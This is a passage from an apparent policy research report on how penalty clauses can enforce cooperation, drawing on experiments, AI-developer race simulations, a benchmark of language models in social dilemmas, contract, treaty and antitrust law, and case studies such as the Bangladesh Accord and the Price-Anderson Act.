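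Pieters's participants renegotiated their shares of the cost, but there was no formal penalty for them to cancel. A refusal was final, and the other partner could not offer money to reverse it. The experiment shows that some people will punish at their own expense, but they might have relented if paid to.

### Developers who commit to safety

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs to build a powerful AI system. In their main examples, a developer that works safely pays 1 per round and moves at a speed of 1, while one that works unsafely pays nothing and moves at 1.5. The first to finish wins a large prize, but if it has taken risks it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

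Without any penalties, their formulas give three ranges for the probability of disaster:

1. Below about 33 per cent, developers earn more in total by working unsafely, and they do so.
2. Between about 33 and 78 per cent, they would earn more if they all worked safely, but most learn to work unsafely.
3. Above about 78 per cent, they learn to work safely.

These figures include only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, safe work could be better for society even when the risk of disaster is much lower. This matters because Han and colleagues treat penalizing unsafe work as over-regulation when the risk is in the lowest range.

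The proposal punishes only developers that have promised to work safely. Before the race, each developer in a pair can offer a commitment, which takes effect only if both agree. A developer that then works unsafely loses speed. The penalty can come from the other developer, which gives up some of its own speed to impose it, or from an outside institution.

When developers punish each other, the strategy that does best in the lower part of the middle range of risk is to commit, keep the commitment, punish a partner that cheats, and work unsafely if the other developer refuses to commit. This deals with the problem of non-signatories, because a developer that refuses can no longer race against a safe and therefore slower rival. At low risk, developers that openly refuse to commit do best. Voluntary commitments therefore increase safety in the middle range without restricting unsafe work at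 low risk. Penalties from an institution have similar effects, though weaker penalties increase safety less in the middle range.

Han and colleagues fix the size of the penalty in advance and have each developer follow its strategy, so the developers cannot renegotiate it. But the speeds in their two main cases suggest when a real punisher would want to forgive.

| Cost of punishing | Punisher's speed | Cheat's speed | Who is ahead? |
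|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 1 | 1.5 | The cheat |
| Low | 0.7 | 0.5 | The punisher |
| High | 0 | 0.5 | The cheat |

If punishing slows the punisher only a little, it puts the punisher in the lead, so the punisher has a strong reason not to forgive the cheat unless offered a large share of the prize. If punishing slows the punisher a lot, the punisher would be behind with or without the penalty, and both developers would move faster by cancelling it. In the simulation, some cheats survive when punishment is inefficient.

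The population can also lose its willingness to punish. Some developers commit and keep their word but never punish. As long as nobody cheats, they earn the same as the punishers, so copying successful strategies doesn't preserve the threat of punishment. The agents that learned to make decisions by consensus had a similar weakness, since they rarely encountered situations in which their threats mattered.

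### Learning agents in a climate agreement

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) study agents that learn by trial and error both what to promise and whether to keep their promises. Four identical countries choose their climate policies every year from 2016 to 2085. Each year has three steps:

1. The countries propose agreements to one another in pairs. A proposal sets how much effort each side will put into reducing methane emissions: none, half or full.
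2. They accept or reject the proposals.
3. They choose their actual policies. A country that does less than the highest level it has accepted pays a penalty, which is the same for a small shortfall as for a large one.

A country's result is the negative of its climate damage and policy costs, so numbers closer to zero are better. If all four countries make the same fixed effort, each gets −21.78 and the total is −87.12. If one reduces its effort, its own result improves to −21.69, but the others fall to −21.87 each and the total falls to −87.32.

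The next table gives the ranges over three training runs when climate damage is at a medium level. The totals exclude the penalties themselves.

| Penalty | Total result for the four countries | Peak warming (°C) | Highest average commitment by any country (1 = full effort) | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54–1.56 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47–1.48 | 0.68 | 5–15 of 69 |
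| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47–1.48 | 0.32 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the countries did worse than if they had all made the same fixed effort. With a low penalty, they did better than that benchmark, even though they broke some commitments. A medium penalty stopped the violations. With a high penalty, the countries again kept every commitment but avoided ambitious ones.

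The reluctance to commit probably comes from how the agents learn. They try different actions to find out what works, so an agent that has accepted an ambitious commitment will sometimes break it by accident and pay the penalty. A real government might be cautious for a similar reason, because an election or a recession could prevent it from keeping its promise. Escape clauses could reduce this reluctance when penalties are high.

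The evidence that high penalties are harmful is thin. Each penalty had only three runs, and the best run with a high penalty was almost as good as those with a medium one. Peak warming hardly changed, so the worse results probably came from how the countries spent their money on reducing emissions and preparing for damage. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and do not claim to predict what real countries would do.

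The countries can make new agreements every year but cannot renegotiate the penalty, which works like a fine that nobody receives. If a real pair of countries could cancel the penalty and split the saving equally, it would have to be twice as large to deter default.

### Language models under a penalty contract

Companies and governments may increasingly rely on language models for advice or negotiation. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such models behave in 1,535 short scenarios based on a public catalogue of AI risks. In one of the 490 scenarios structured as a prisoner's dilemma, the model plays a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice.

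Across 15 models, both sides cooperated in an average of 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. The rate ranged from 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, both sides defaulted in an average of 91 per cent of the games.

Cobben and colleagues then added a penalty contract to the scenarios for six of the models. The added text told each model that both sides had signed a binding contract, and that it would face significant financial penalties if it failed to take a named action. There were four versions of the text, including one in formal language and one that appealed to moral duty. The researchers tested four other changes in the same way:

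| Change | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will take the cooperative action |
| Contract | A binding contract commits the other side to that action |
| Mediator | A trusted mediator recommends that the model take it |
| Penalty contract | The model will pay a penalty if it does not take it |
| Side payment | The other side will pay the model for taking it |

All five changes raised the share of socially best outcomes from a baseline of 62 per cent. The contract that bound only the other side raised it least, by 3 percentage points, and the mediator raised it most, by 31 points. The penalty contract's effect was in between.

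The mediator's success makes the effect of the penalty hard to interpret. Its recommendation worked better than any other change, even though a mediator cannot punish anyone. The penalty contract also specifies which action to take, so a model that appears to respond to the threat may instead be following a suggestion. A better test would specify the same action in every version and change only the size of the penalty. If the models respond to the penalty itself, they should cooperate more often once it exceeds the gain from default.

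The models could not renegotiate the penalty. They made a single choice and never learned whether the other side had defaulted. The experiment also did not specify the penalty's size, who would receive it or how it would be collected, so it cannot distinguish a fine paid to the other side from one that both sides would want to cancel. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their providers have withdrawn two of them, so the results may not describe newer systems.

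### Small stakes, fixed rules and assumed enforcement

The sums in Pieters's experiment were small. A participant who gained 15 units by reopening the rule stood to earn about €0.63, and only if the computer selected that period for payment. Refusing to renegotiate also cost little. A company would probably think harder before abandoning a safety programme out of anger, but a government with angry voters might find it easier to punish a defaulter than to forgive one. Larger payments in the laboratory would help to test the effect of higher stakes, but not the effect of pressure from voters.

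The rules also left out most of what happens in a real renegotiation, where parties can make threats, apologise, offer side payments or wait for the others to give in. Pieters's computer instead divided the gains equally. The theory depends heavily on such details, especially on how the parties divide what they save by cancelling a penalty.

Kosfeld and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues all assume that the enforcer knows who defaulted and can always impose the penalty. Their results therefore provide little evidence about group penalties, unreliable inspectors or courts that refuse to enforce a contract. Simulated agents have only the motives their designers give them, so simulations cannot show whether real parties would be angry enough to punish a default.

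A more direct test could use the four-party example. Four people would choose their contributions, see who had defaulted, and then have a few minutes to talk, offer one another money and cancel the penalty by unanimous vote. With a penalty of 7, the theory predicts that a fine paid to the other players will deter default, but a fine that is destroyed or a group penalty will not. If people still contributed under a group penalty they were free to cancel, the theory would understate how well punishment works. Repeating the test with larger sums and with experienced negotiators would show whether that result was likely to hold outside the laboratory.

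## Legal analysis: which penalties can be enforced and changed

The theory mostly assumed that an enforcer exists. In practice, the enforcer is usually a judge or arbitrator applying law that the parties did not write and cannot always exclude. That law may reduce the penalty, let the parties cancel it, or forbid the agreement.

### The rule against penal clauses

Courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, do not enforce every sum that a contract requires a party to pay if it defaults. Lawyers call such a sum a "penalty" only if it fails the courts' test, and "penal" has that narrower meaning here.

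The rule grew out of the bond, a device much like a modern deposit. According to the UK Supreme Court in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), people in the 16th century often secured a promise with a bond that obliged them to pay a fixed sum unless they kept it. The holder could claim the whole sum without proving any loss. Courts of equity came to treat the bond merely as security and limited holders to their actual loss, with interest and costs.

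American courts generally enforce liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance, if the sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. This difficulty helps justify such a sum in a safety agreement, because an accident that did not happen is hard to price. A wish to deter default does not by itself justify a higher sum.

English law is now more tolerant of clauses meant to deter breach. In the Cavendish case, Mr Makdessi and a co-owner sold a large stake in a Middle Eastern advertising group for up to $147.5 million. A seller who then competed with the group would lose the instalments still due to him, and the buyer could purchase his remaining shares at a reduced price. The court upheld both terms. According to the leading judgment, a clause is penal if its burden on the defaulter is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the innocent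 party in performance. A clause is not penal merely because it aims to deter breach, but the innocent party has no legitimate interest in simply punishing the defaulter.

The court also upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a retail car park. Mondaq's case note *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi* identifies keeping spaces free for shoppers and funding the scheme as the two interests behind the charge. Parties to a safety programme could make a similar argument, because they too share a facility that works only if most people follow the rules.

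A 1914 case also helps them. The House of Lords allowed the tyre maker Dunlop to claim £5 for every item a dealer sold below the list price. A single such sale did Dunlop almost no harm, but widespread undercutting could have disrupted its whole distribution system. A single default on a safety contribution may likewise do little damage, but a great deal if other parties also default. The UK Supreme Court has added that when well-advised parties of similar bargaining power negotiate a clause, courts should start from a strong presumption that the parties are the best judges of what is legitimate.

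Civil-law courts usually reduce an excessive penalty instead of refusing to enforce it. The judgment lists civil codes with such a rule, including those of France, Switzerland, Belgium and Italy. It also lists Germany's, where the rule applies only to non-commercial contracts.

| Legal system | Usual test | Result if the sum is too high |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Is it reasonable, given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proof? | The clause fails, but ordinary damages remain |
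| England | Is it out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in performance? | The clause fails, but ordinary damages remain |
| Many civil-law countries | Is it manifestly excessive? | The court reduces the sum |

Courts also differ in the date from which they assess a penalty. English courts judge the clause as of the date the parties signed. A civil-law court that looks at the harm a default actually caused may be more lenient toward the defaulting party if, by luck, no accident followed. Parties can reduce this risk by recording in the agreement how much they think each contribution is worth and why.

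### Why a fine limited to the harm can still deter

In the four-party example, a party that defaults gains 6 and the other three lose 12 in total. A fine of 9 paid to those three is large enough to deter default but smaller than their loss, so even a court that allowed only compensation would have little reason to strike it down. Qin's two limits leave the same kind of gap for a fine in the two-party case.

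The gap is not an accident of the numbers. Suppose a contribution costs c and gives each of n parties a benefit of b. A defaulter gains c − b, and the others lose (n − 1)b. The loss is at least as large as the gain whenever

nb ≥ c,

which is also the condition for the contribution to be worth making. If the parties can always prove a default and the full loss from it, a rule that limits fines to the harm never prevents them from deterring default on a worthwhile contribution.

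The rule causes more trouble when those conditions fail. If only half of all defaults are detected, the fine must be at least 12 to deter default, which equals the others' entire loss. If only a third are detected, it must be at least 18, which is more than the harm can justify. A strict court could also refuse to count benefits that the parties cannot prove. If they could prove only 4 of the 12, a fine limited to that amount would not deter anyone.

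Setting the fine too high is dangerous mainly for schemes that need a fine above the harm. Suppose the parties agree on 40 and an English court finds this penal. The contributors can still claim ordinary damages, and if they can prove their full loss of 12, default remains unprofitable. But the whistle-blowing clause against bribery depended on a named defaulter paying 42, so ordinary damages would not be enough to sustain it.

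### Deposits, options and group penalties

Paying the money in advance does not avoid the rule, because under English law a deposit kept after a default can still count as a penalty. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, refused to let a seller of land in Jamaica keep a deposit of 25 per cent when the customary amount was 10 per cent. A deposit of 7 in the four-party example should be safe, because it is less than the loss of 12, and the contributors would not have to sue for it. Qin notes that escrow accounts and performance bonds are already standard in property and construction.

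Parties can sometimes avoid the rule against penalties by giving each other a choice. In England, the rule applies only to the consequences of breaching a contract. If an agreement requires each party to contribute and fines it for defaulting, the fine can be penal. If the agreement instead lets each party either contribute 10 or pay the others 9, a party that pays has not breached the contract, though its incentives are the same as under an equal fine. But courts look at the substance of a term and may apply the rule if the choice is really a duty with a fine attached. The Australian High Court has applied the rule to some payments that do not depend on a breach. The UK Supreme Court declined to follow it, partly because doing so would open many ordinary commercial terms to challenge.

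The same distinction might protect a group penalty. Suppose four parties each owe an outsider 7 whenever the total is short. If one party fails to contribute, the other three owe the money without having broken any promise, so an English court might treat the payment as part of the original bargain. If the court applied the penalty rule anyway, whoever defended the payment would have to explain what legitimate interest it served. A public safety body that bears the cost of accidents could explain its interest much more easily than an outsider with nothing at stake. Such a body was also the safer choice against bribery.

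### Promises not to renegotiate

In *Beatty v Guggenheim* (1919), a New York case that Attar and colleagues quote, Judge Cardozo wrote, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." A later agreement between the same parties is also a contract, so the earlier one does not override it. If the first contract forbids changes, the parties can use the second to remove both the prohibition and the penalty.

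Many commercial contracts do contain a weaker restriction, a no-oral-modification clause, which makes changes invalid unless they are in writing and signed. The UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018) gives such clauses legal effect in England. Rock rented an office from MWB and fell more than £12,000 behind on its payments. The trial judge found that an MWB credit controller had agreed by telephone to spread the debt over the rest of the term. Her boss rejected the plan, and MWB sued for the arrears. The Supreme Court held that the new schedule was invalid because nobody had signed anything.

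The clause mattered in that case because MWB wanted to keep the original terms. After a default in the four-party example, all four parties may want to cancel the penalty, and they can do so by signing a document. Lord Briggs explains in a separate judgment that a restriction on changes binds the parties only as long as at least one of them wants to keep it. He would let them remove the clause orally if they did so expressly, but Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, would require the agreed formalities.

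A formality could protect a penalty if it were expensive enough. Suppose the parties face a group penalty of 7 each, divide any net saving equally, and must spend K in total to make a valid change. A defaulter then ends with 12 − K/4, so K must be at least 24 to deter default. Ordinary signing procedures cost far less than that. Requiring a vote in each country's parliament might cost enough, but it would also obstruct useful changes.

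English law also makes forgiving a penalty slightly harder. A promise normally binds only if the other side gives something in return, and an 1884 House of Lords decision makes it doubtful whether a promise to accept less than the full debt meets this requirement. The UK Supreme Court said that decision was probably ripe for re-examination but left the question open. A contributor that forgave its share of a fine without getting anything in return might therefore be able to change its mind. The defaulter can usually avoid this problem by having the release signed as a deed, a formal document that binds even if nothing is given in return.

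Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that parties can be better off if the law holds them to their original contract even when both later want to change it. This reasoning, which the theory of renegotiation shares, answers the objection that the law should always respect the parties' latest wishes, because when they signed, they wanted to be unable to forgive a default. However, a general ban on changes would also block useful ones, and some parties might never sign a long agreement without the chance to improve its terms later. Under a narrower rule, the law would disregard only changes that reduce a penalty after a default.

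Even that rule would have a gap, because courts hear contract cases only when somebody brings a claim. If all four parties have agreed to forgive the defaulter, none of them will ask a judge to enforce the original penalty, whether or not their agreement is legally valid. Penalties that destroy money are especially vulnerable to this, since nobody is waiting to be paid. A court can hold the parties to their original terms only if someone outside the group has both a right to sue and a reason to do so.

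### Rights that belong to an outsider

Many legal systems allow a contract to create such a right. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit the outsider and nothing in the contract shows that the parties intended otherwise. Once the outsider has accepted the term and told the party that owes the benefit, the parties generally cannot cancel or change the right without the outsider's consent. The same applies if the outsider relies on the term and the party that owes the benefit knew, or should have foreseen, that this would happen.

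This default rule protects the outsider only if the contract does not reserve the power to cancel the outsider's right. The agreement should therefore state that no change is valid without the outsider's consent, and the outsider should accept in writing on the day of signing. American law is broadly similar. The parties can make the right irrevocable from the start. Otherwise, they usually lose the power to cancel it once the outsider relies on it, sues on it, or accepts it at their request. A simpler solution is to make the outsider a fifth party to the contract, so that every change needs its signature.

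For treaties, the corresponding rule is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Under the convention, a treaty can give a right to a state that is not a party to it, and that state is presumed to accept unless it indicates otherwise. Article 37(2) bars the parties from revoking or modifying the right without that state's consent if it is established that they intended such consent to be required.

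| | English contracts | Treaties under Article 37(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the right | Any outsider the contract identifies | A third state |
| What makes it irrevocable | Acceptance or reliance, unless the contract says otherwise | Proof that the parties intended it to be |
| Who can enforce it | The outsider, in an ordinary court | The third state, if a court has jurisdiction |

Because of the difference in the second row, a treaty should state explicitly that an outsider's right is irrevocable, whereas in England the outsider's acceptance is often enough to protect it. The convention's article covers only states, so a charity or private custodian would need a right under another body of law.

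In both cases, the outsider can still give up the money. The theory requires it to insist on payment, but the law cannot make it do so.

### Amendment, withdrawal and courts for states

States can amend a treaty by agreement, just as firms can amend a contract. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, an amendment to a treaty with several parties does not bind a state that refuses to accept it. So when a fine is paid to the other parties, no contributor can lose its share without its consent.

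Some treaties instead allow a majority to change the terms for everyone, which weakens that protection. Suppose three of the four parties can amend the agreement and party 1 owes a fine of 9, or 3 to each of the others. Party 1 can win the votes of parties 2 and 3 by paying each of them slightly more than 3, leaving party 4 with nothing. Party 1 then pays just over 6 instead of 9, which is barely enough to deter default. With a fine of 8, it would pay about 5.3, and defaulting would be profitable. The treaty should therefore exempt accrued penalties from majority amendment.

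A state may also avoid future penalties by leaving the treaty. Most treaties set a notice period for withdrawal. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the convention allows it only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Leaving does not normally cancel earlier obligations, so a state that has already defaulted still owes its fine.

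But a notice period only delays free-riding. In the four-party example, a state that leaves while the other three carry on gains 6 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that gain has a present value of 60, so a one-off exit fee would have to be about ten times the smallest fine that deters a single default. The fee would still be less than the loss to the other three, which is 12 a year, or 120 in present value. Few governments seem likely to agree to such a fee, but they might more readily accept a long notice period with a deposit that the treaty returns only at the end.

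These sums are also hard to collect. No international court has automatic jurisdiction over every state. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented, in the treaty itself or in some other way. If a state ignores a judgment, the winner can turn to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. National courts often cannot order or enforce payment, because states are immune from many claims and their property has further protection against seizure.

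States that instead rely on withholding contributions should write that punishment into the treaty. The convention allows parties to suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but its conditions do not cover every punishment. In the self-enforcing plan described earlier, parties 3 and 4 stop contributing for a year after party 1 defaults. Party 2 also loses protection, even though it has done nothing wrong. Unless the treaty authorises this response, party 2 could complain that parties 3 and 4 have defaulted too.

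### When competition law forbids the agreement

Courts can enforce contracts between rival companies, but these companies also face competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies American law to the companies that build the most advanced AI. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Under the per se rule, courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

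On Felstead's analysis, the main kinds of safety agreement between rivals would probably fare as follows:

| What the companies agree to do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Test each other's systems or build test models together | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| Share reports of safety incidents | Usually low risk, but release dates and pricing plans could raise concerns |
| Keep prices above a minimum to pay for safety work | Per se rule |
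| Pause development when a system fails a safety test | A considerable risk of the per se rule |

Felstead does not discuss penalties between rivals, but their legal position probably depends on what they enforce. A fine for failing to pay for joint safety tests supports an agreement that is likely to be lawful, while a fine for releasing a system during a pause strengthens a restriction on output. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so if the pause is unlawful, the fine is probably unenforceable too.

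Even a lawful fine could harm competition, depending on its design. A fine that rises with each sale could push up prices, and one that a large company can easily afford might ruin a small competitor. Passing the penalty test is no defence to a competition claim. Dunlop's £5 charge passed, but it protected minimum retail prices, which British competition law now generally forbids a manufacturer to impose.

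Pauses present an awkward choice. Felstead discusses four versions of a proposal by Alaga and Schuett, under which AI developers would stop certain work when any of them finds dangerous capabilities in a model:

1. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement. But there is no penalty either.
2. If the companies sign a contract to pause, they can attach a penalty, but they have also supplied the agreement that Section 1 requires.
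3. If each company signs separately with the same independent auditor, which tells them all when to pause, they have a better argument for the rule of reason. A court could still regard the arrangement as a coordinated limit on output.
4. If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not violate competition law.

So the feature that makes a promise credible also makes it legally riskier to make. For a pause with serious penalties, legislation looks much safer than a private contract.

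Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage even agreements that would survive a challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025 but not their unreleased ones, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of scrutiny may explain why. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can ask the department whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, but a favourable answer does not bind the department in future or stop private plaintiffs from suing.

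The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that qualifying joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and it allows them to limit damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. Many joint testing programmes could qualify, but Felstead reads the act's exclusions as ruling out restrictions on output, which probably include pauses. He proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. He also suggests further study of the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to make voluntary agreements with the President's approval and gives them a possible defence against competition claims.

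## The record of actual agreements

The law allows parties to write a fine large enough to deter default, but neither the Bangladesh Accord nor the Kyoto Protocol sets a sum that a defaulter must pay. The table compares these two agreements with the American system for nuclear accidents and the European Union's rules on government borrowing.

| Agreement | What the parties share | Cost of default on paper | Who can soften it | What has happened |
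|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord (2013) | Inspections, training and factory repairs | Whatever arbitrators order | The unions that bring a claim | Two brands settled and paid |
| Price-Anderson Act | Damage from a nuclear accident | Claims on the plant and possible loss of its licence | Congress; the regulator can only postpone payment | No owner has yet had to pay |
| Kyoto Protocol | Cuts in emissions | A tougher target in the next period | The defaulter, by leaving or refusing a new target | Canada left and paid nothing |
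| EU fiscal rules | Limits on borrowing | A fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP | The European Commission and the other governments | Spain and Portugal paid nothing |

The penalty disappeared in the two cases where the defaulter itself, or governments that might later default too, made the decision. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is what renegotiation theory predicts.

### The Bangladesh Accord

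In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history on the programme's website, 40 brands and retailers signed the first Accord after the collapse. Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions also signed. By July 2015, the number of companies had risen to 220.

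The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) required each brand to help pay for running the programme, in proportion to its share of the signatories' garment production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Brands also had to negotiate terms that made safety repairs "financially feasible" for their supplier factories, and they could lend, invest or pay for the work directly.

It is easy to prove that a brand has not paid its fee, but much harder to prove that a supplier could not afford stronger columns or a new fire door, because that depends on the factory's other costs and customers. Brands also have a reason to free-ride on repairs, since a building that one brand pays to strengthen is equally safe for every other brand that buys from the factory.

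Under the Accord, a factory that refused to take part would, after warnings, lose the signatories' business, but the text set no fine for brands. A complaint went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives, at most three of each, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

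Because the unions had signed the agreement, the brands could not agree among themselves to cancel a claim. The unions also represent the workers endangered by late repairs, so they resemble the kind of outsider that works best in theory, one that loses from a default and has less reason to take a bribe.

#### Two claims and two settlements

IndustriALL and UNI began arbitration against one brand in July 2016 and another in October. They accused both of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to make those repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), an early ruling in the two cases, describes how the steering committee had tried and failed to resolve them. In the second case, the three union representatives found merit in the charge and the three company representatives found none. The chair noted only that the unions could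 pursue the charge further.

The brands then argued that there was nothing to appeal because the committee had made no decision. The arbitrators accepted the committee's written record of its disagreement as sufficient and allowed both claims to proceed. If they had agreed with the brands, the companies' representatives could have blocked a claim against any brand whenever the chair declined to break a tie.

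The brands also complained about serious gaps in the arbitration clause, which named neither a place for the arbitration nor an institution to run it. Both brands still accepted a standard set of procedural rules "for the purposes of the current dispute only". Without that concession, the unions might have spent years arguing about the clause before anyone considered the repairs.

In both Bangladesh Accord arbitrations, the unions wanted the brand to pay repair costs into escrow, give workers extra pay for hazardous conditions, and cover interest and legal costs. The arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had defaulted. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the parties reported one settlement in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, two months before a planned hearing.

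The settlements only suspended the cases. Each set conditions to be met by 30 April and allowed any party to restart the case after 15 May. The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018, once the parties had confirmed that the brands had met their obligations. This protected the unions against a second default, because they gave up their claims only after the brands had performed.

IndustriALL reports that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 per factory. The brand also paid $300,000 into a fund that supports the two federations' work in global supply chains. The size of the first settlement is unclear. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* mentions only "substantial funds" for repairs. When both cases closed, IndustriALL (2018) said the brands had paid more than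 $2.3 million, but the second settlement alone comes to $2.3 million.

A settlement is a form of renegotiation, but here the brands still had to pay for defaulting, because they needed the consent of unions that had a reason to hold out for repairs. Even so, the penalty looks weak. Most of the second brand's payment went towards repairs that it should already have helped to make affordable, and the additional payment was only 15 per cent of the amount for repairs.

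If a brand saves 10 by defaulting but pays 11.5 when the unions pursue it, defaulting is profitable on average unless the chance of a claim is at least 87 per cent. Legal costs and bad publicity would add to the penalty, but the arbitrators kept the brands' names confidential, which protected them from much of the publicity.

Other companies' lawyers noticed the cases. The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* (2021) quotes a law firm, which warned companies considering the 2018 agreement that its commitments had a "potentially far-reaching impact." Such a warning might make a brand more careful or persuade it not to sign.

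Two claims against more than 200 signatories could mean that nearly all of them complied, or that the unions could afford to pursue only the clearest cases.

#### What changed at each renewal

| Agreement | Length | Companies | Main change to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 Accord | Five years | 40 at first, 220 by July 2015 | Binding arbitration |
| 2018 Transition Accord | Three years | Over 190 | A named place and institution for arbitration |
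| 2021 International Accord | Just over two years | Over 175 in the first year | An optional, simpler form of arbitration |
| 2023 International Accord | Three years, then three more automatically | 300 by September 2026 | Mediation, a single arbitrator and monitoring of requests for repair money |

The Bangladesh Accord (2018) placed any arbitration in The Hague, under the Permanent Court of Arbitration. This closed the gap the brands had complained about.

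When an agreement expires, the parties can drop its penalty even if nobody has defaulted. Inside Retail's *A new accord to protect garment workers is in effect* (2021) reports that in 2021 the brands and factory owners preferred a new framework that would not be legally binding. The unions refused to endorse it. The parties extended the old agreement by three months, then agreed on a new one that kept arbitration and, according to UNI Global Union, added a streamlined version of it. The unions' refusal probably worked because the brands valued their endorsement. Companies with no such partner could have let the penalty lapse.

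The International Accord (2023) created a framework agreement with separate programmes for each country. It addresses some of the problems from the 2016 cases. A staff member now investigates a dispute before the steering committee considers it. If a supplier says that it cannot afford repairs, staff monitor the case and refer unmet requests for money to the committee. This should produce better evidence about the obligation that was hardest to prove. However, the text omits the 21-day limit and majority-vote rule of 2013 and leaves the timetable to a separate procedure.

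The fees are low for large companies. The International Accord's *2023 Bangladesh CSSP Annual Signatory Fees Year 3* (2025) lists a 2026 fee of $84,000 for a brand that buys at least $500 million of clothing a year from Bangladesh. A second table from the International Accord (2025) lists another $57,750 for the central organisation. Together, these fees are less than 0.03 per cent of the brand's purchases. Many companies would probably pay that much to protect their reputations, even if no one could take them to arbitration.

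The record number of signatories that the International Accord (2026) announced in September 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the penalties work. Progress on repairs is a stricter test. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) puts average progress in Bangladesh at 81 per cent, with hazards outstanding at hundreds of factories. This progress cannot all be attributed to arbitration, because the programme also publishes inspection reports and cuts off factories that refuse to cooperate.

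A brand can also avoid future obligations by not signing the next agreement. Hugo Boss joined the Pakistan programme in 2023 but did not renew in January 2026. Unions and campaigners criticised the decision and pointed to blocked exits and other hazards at factories linked to the company. Textalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026) reports that the company then reversed its decision and attributed the change to discussions with the Accord, industry partners and suppliers. Public pressure may have brought the company back when the contract could not, but Hugo Boss was still outside the programme for a year. A less familiar brand might have faced no pressure.

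The Bangladesh Safety Agreement (BSA) expires on 31 December 2026. Textalks reports that the parties are preparing to negotiate its renewal, and the International Accord's *Annual Fee* page lists the 2027 fees as "Subject to BSA Renewal". The framework agreement continues until 2029 unless a party gives 90 days' notice. FashionUnited's *Fashion brands reaffirm support for Pakistan Accord for factory safety* (2026) reports that the Pakistan programme will also continue automatically.

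Automatic renewal improves the unions' bargaining position because a brand that wants weaker terms has to end an existing agreement. With a fixed expiry date, the unions have to win the penalty again when the agreement expires.

### The Price-Anderson system

The owners of American nuclear reactors also share costs, but Congress sets their shares. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident at any reactor costs more than that, all the owners pay towards the excess. Each owner pays at most about $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus up to 5 per cent for legal costs, and no more than about $25 million per reactor in a year.

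Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. Insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 participating reactors pay the remaining $4.5 billion over two years, which comes to about $47 million per reactor.

An owner might refuse to pay for an accident at somebody else's plant. The Act therefore requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, to make sure the money will be available. The regulator can guarantee an owner's payment and recover the money later. In return, it can demand a claim on the plant and its revenue, and the owner's advance consent to losing its licence automatically. For most owners, losing the licence would cost much more than paying.

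The owners cannot agree among themselves to forgive a default. The regulator may postpone a payment that would cause hardship to a company with several reactors, but it must later collect the money with interest. This makes the Act's hardship provision safer than an escape clause that cancels the debt, because a company gains little by exaggerating its difficulties.

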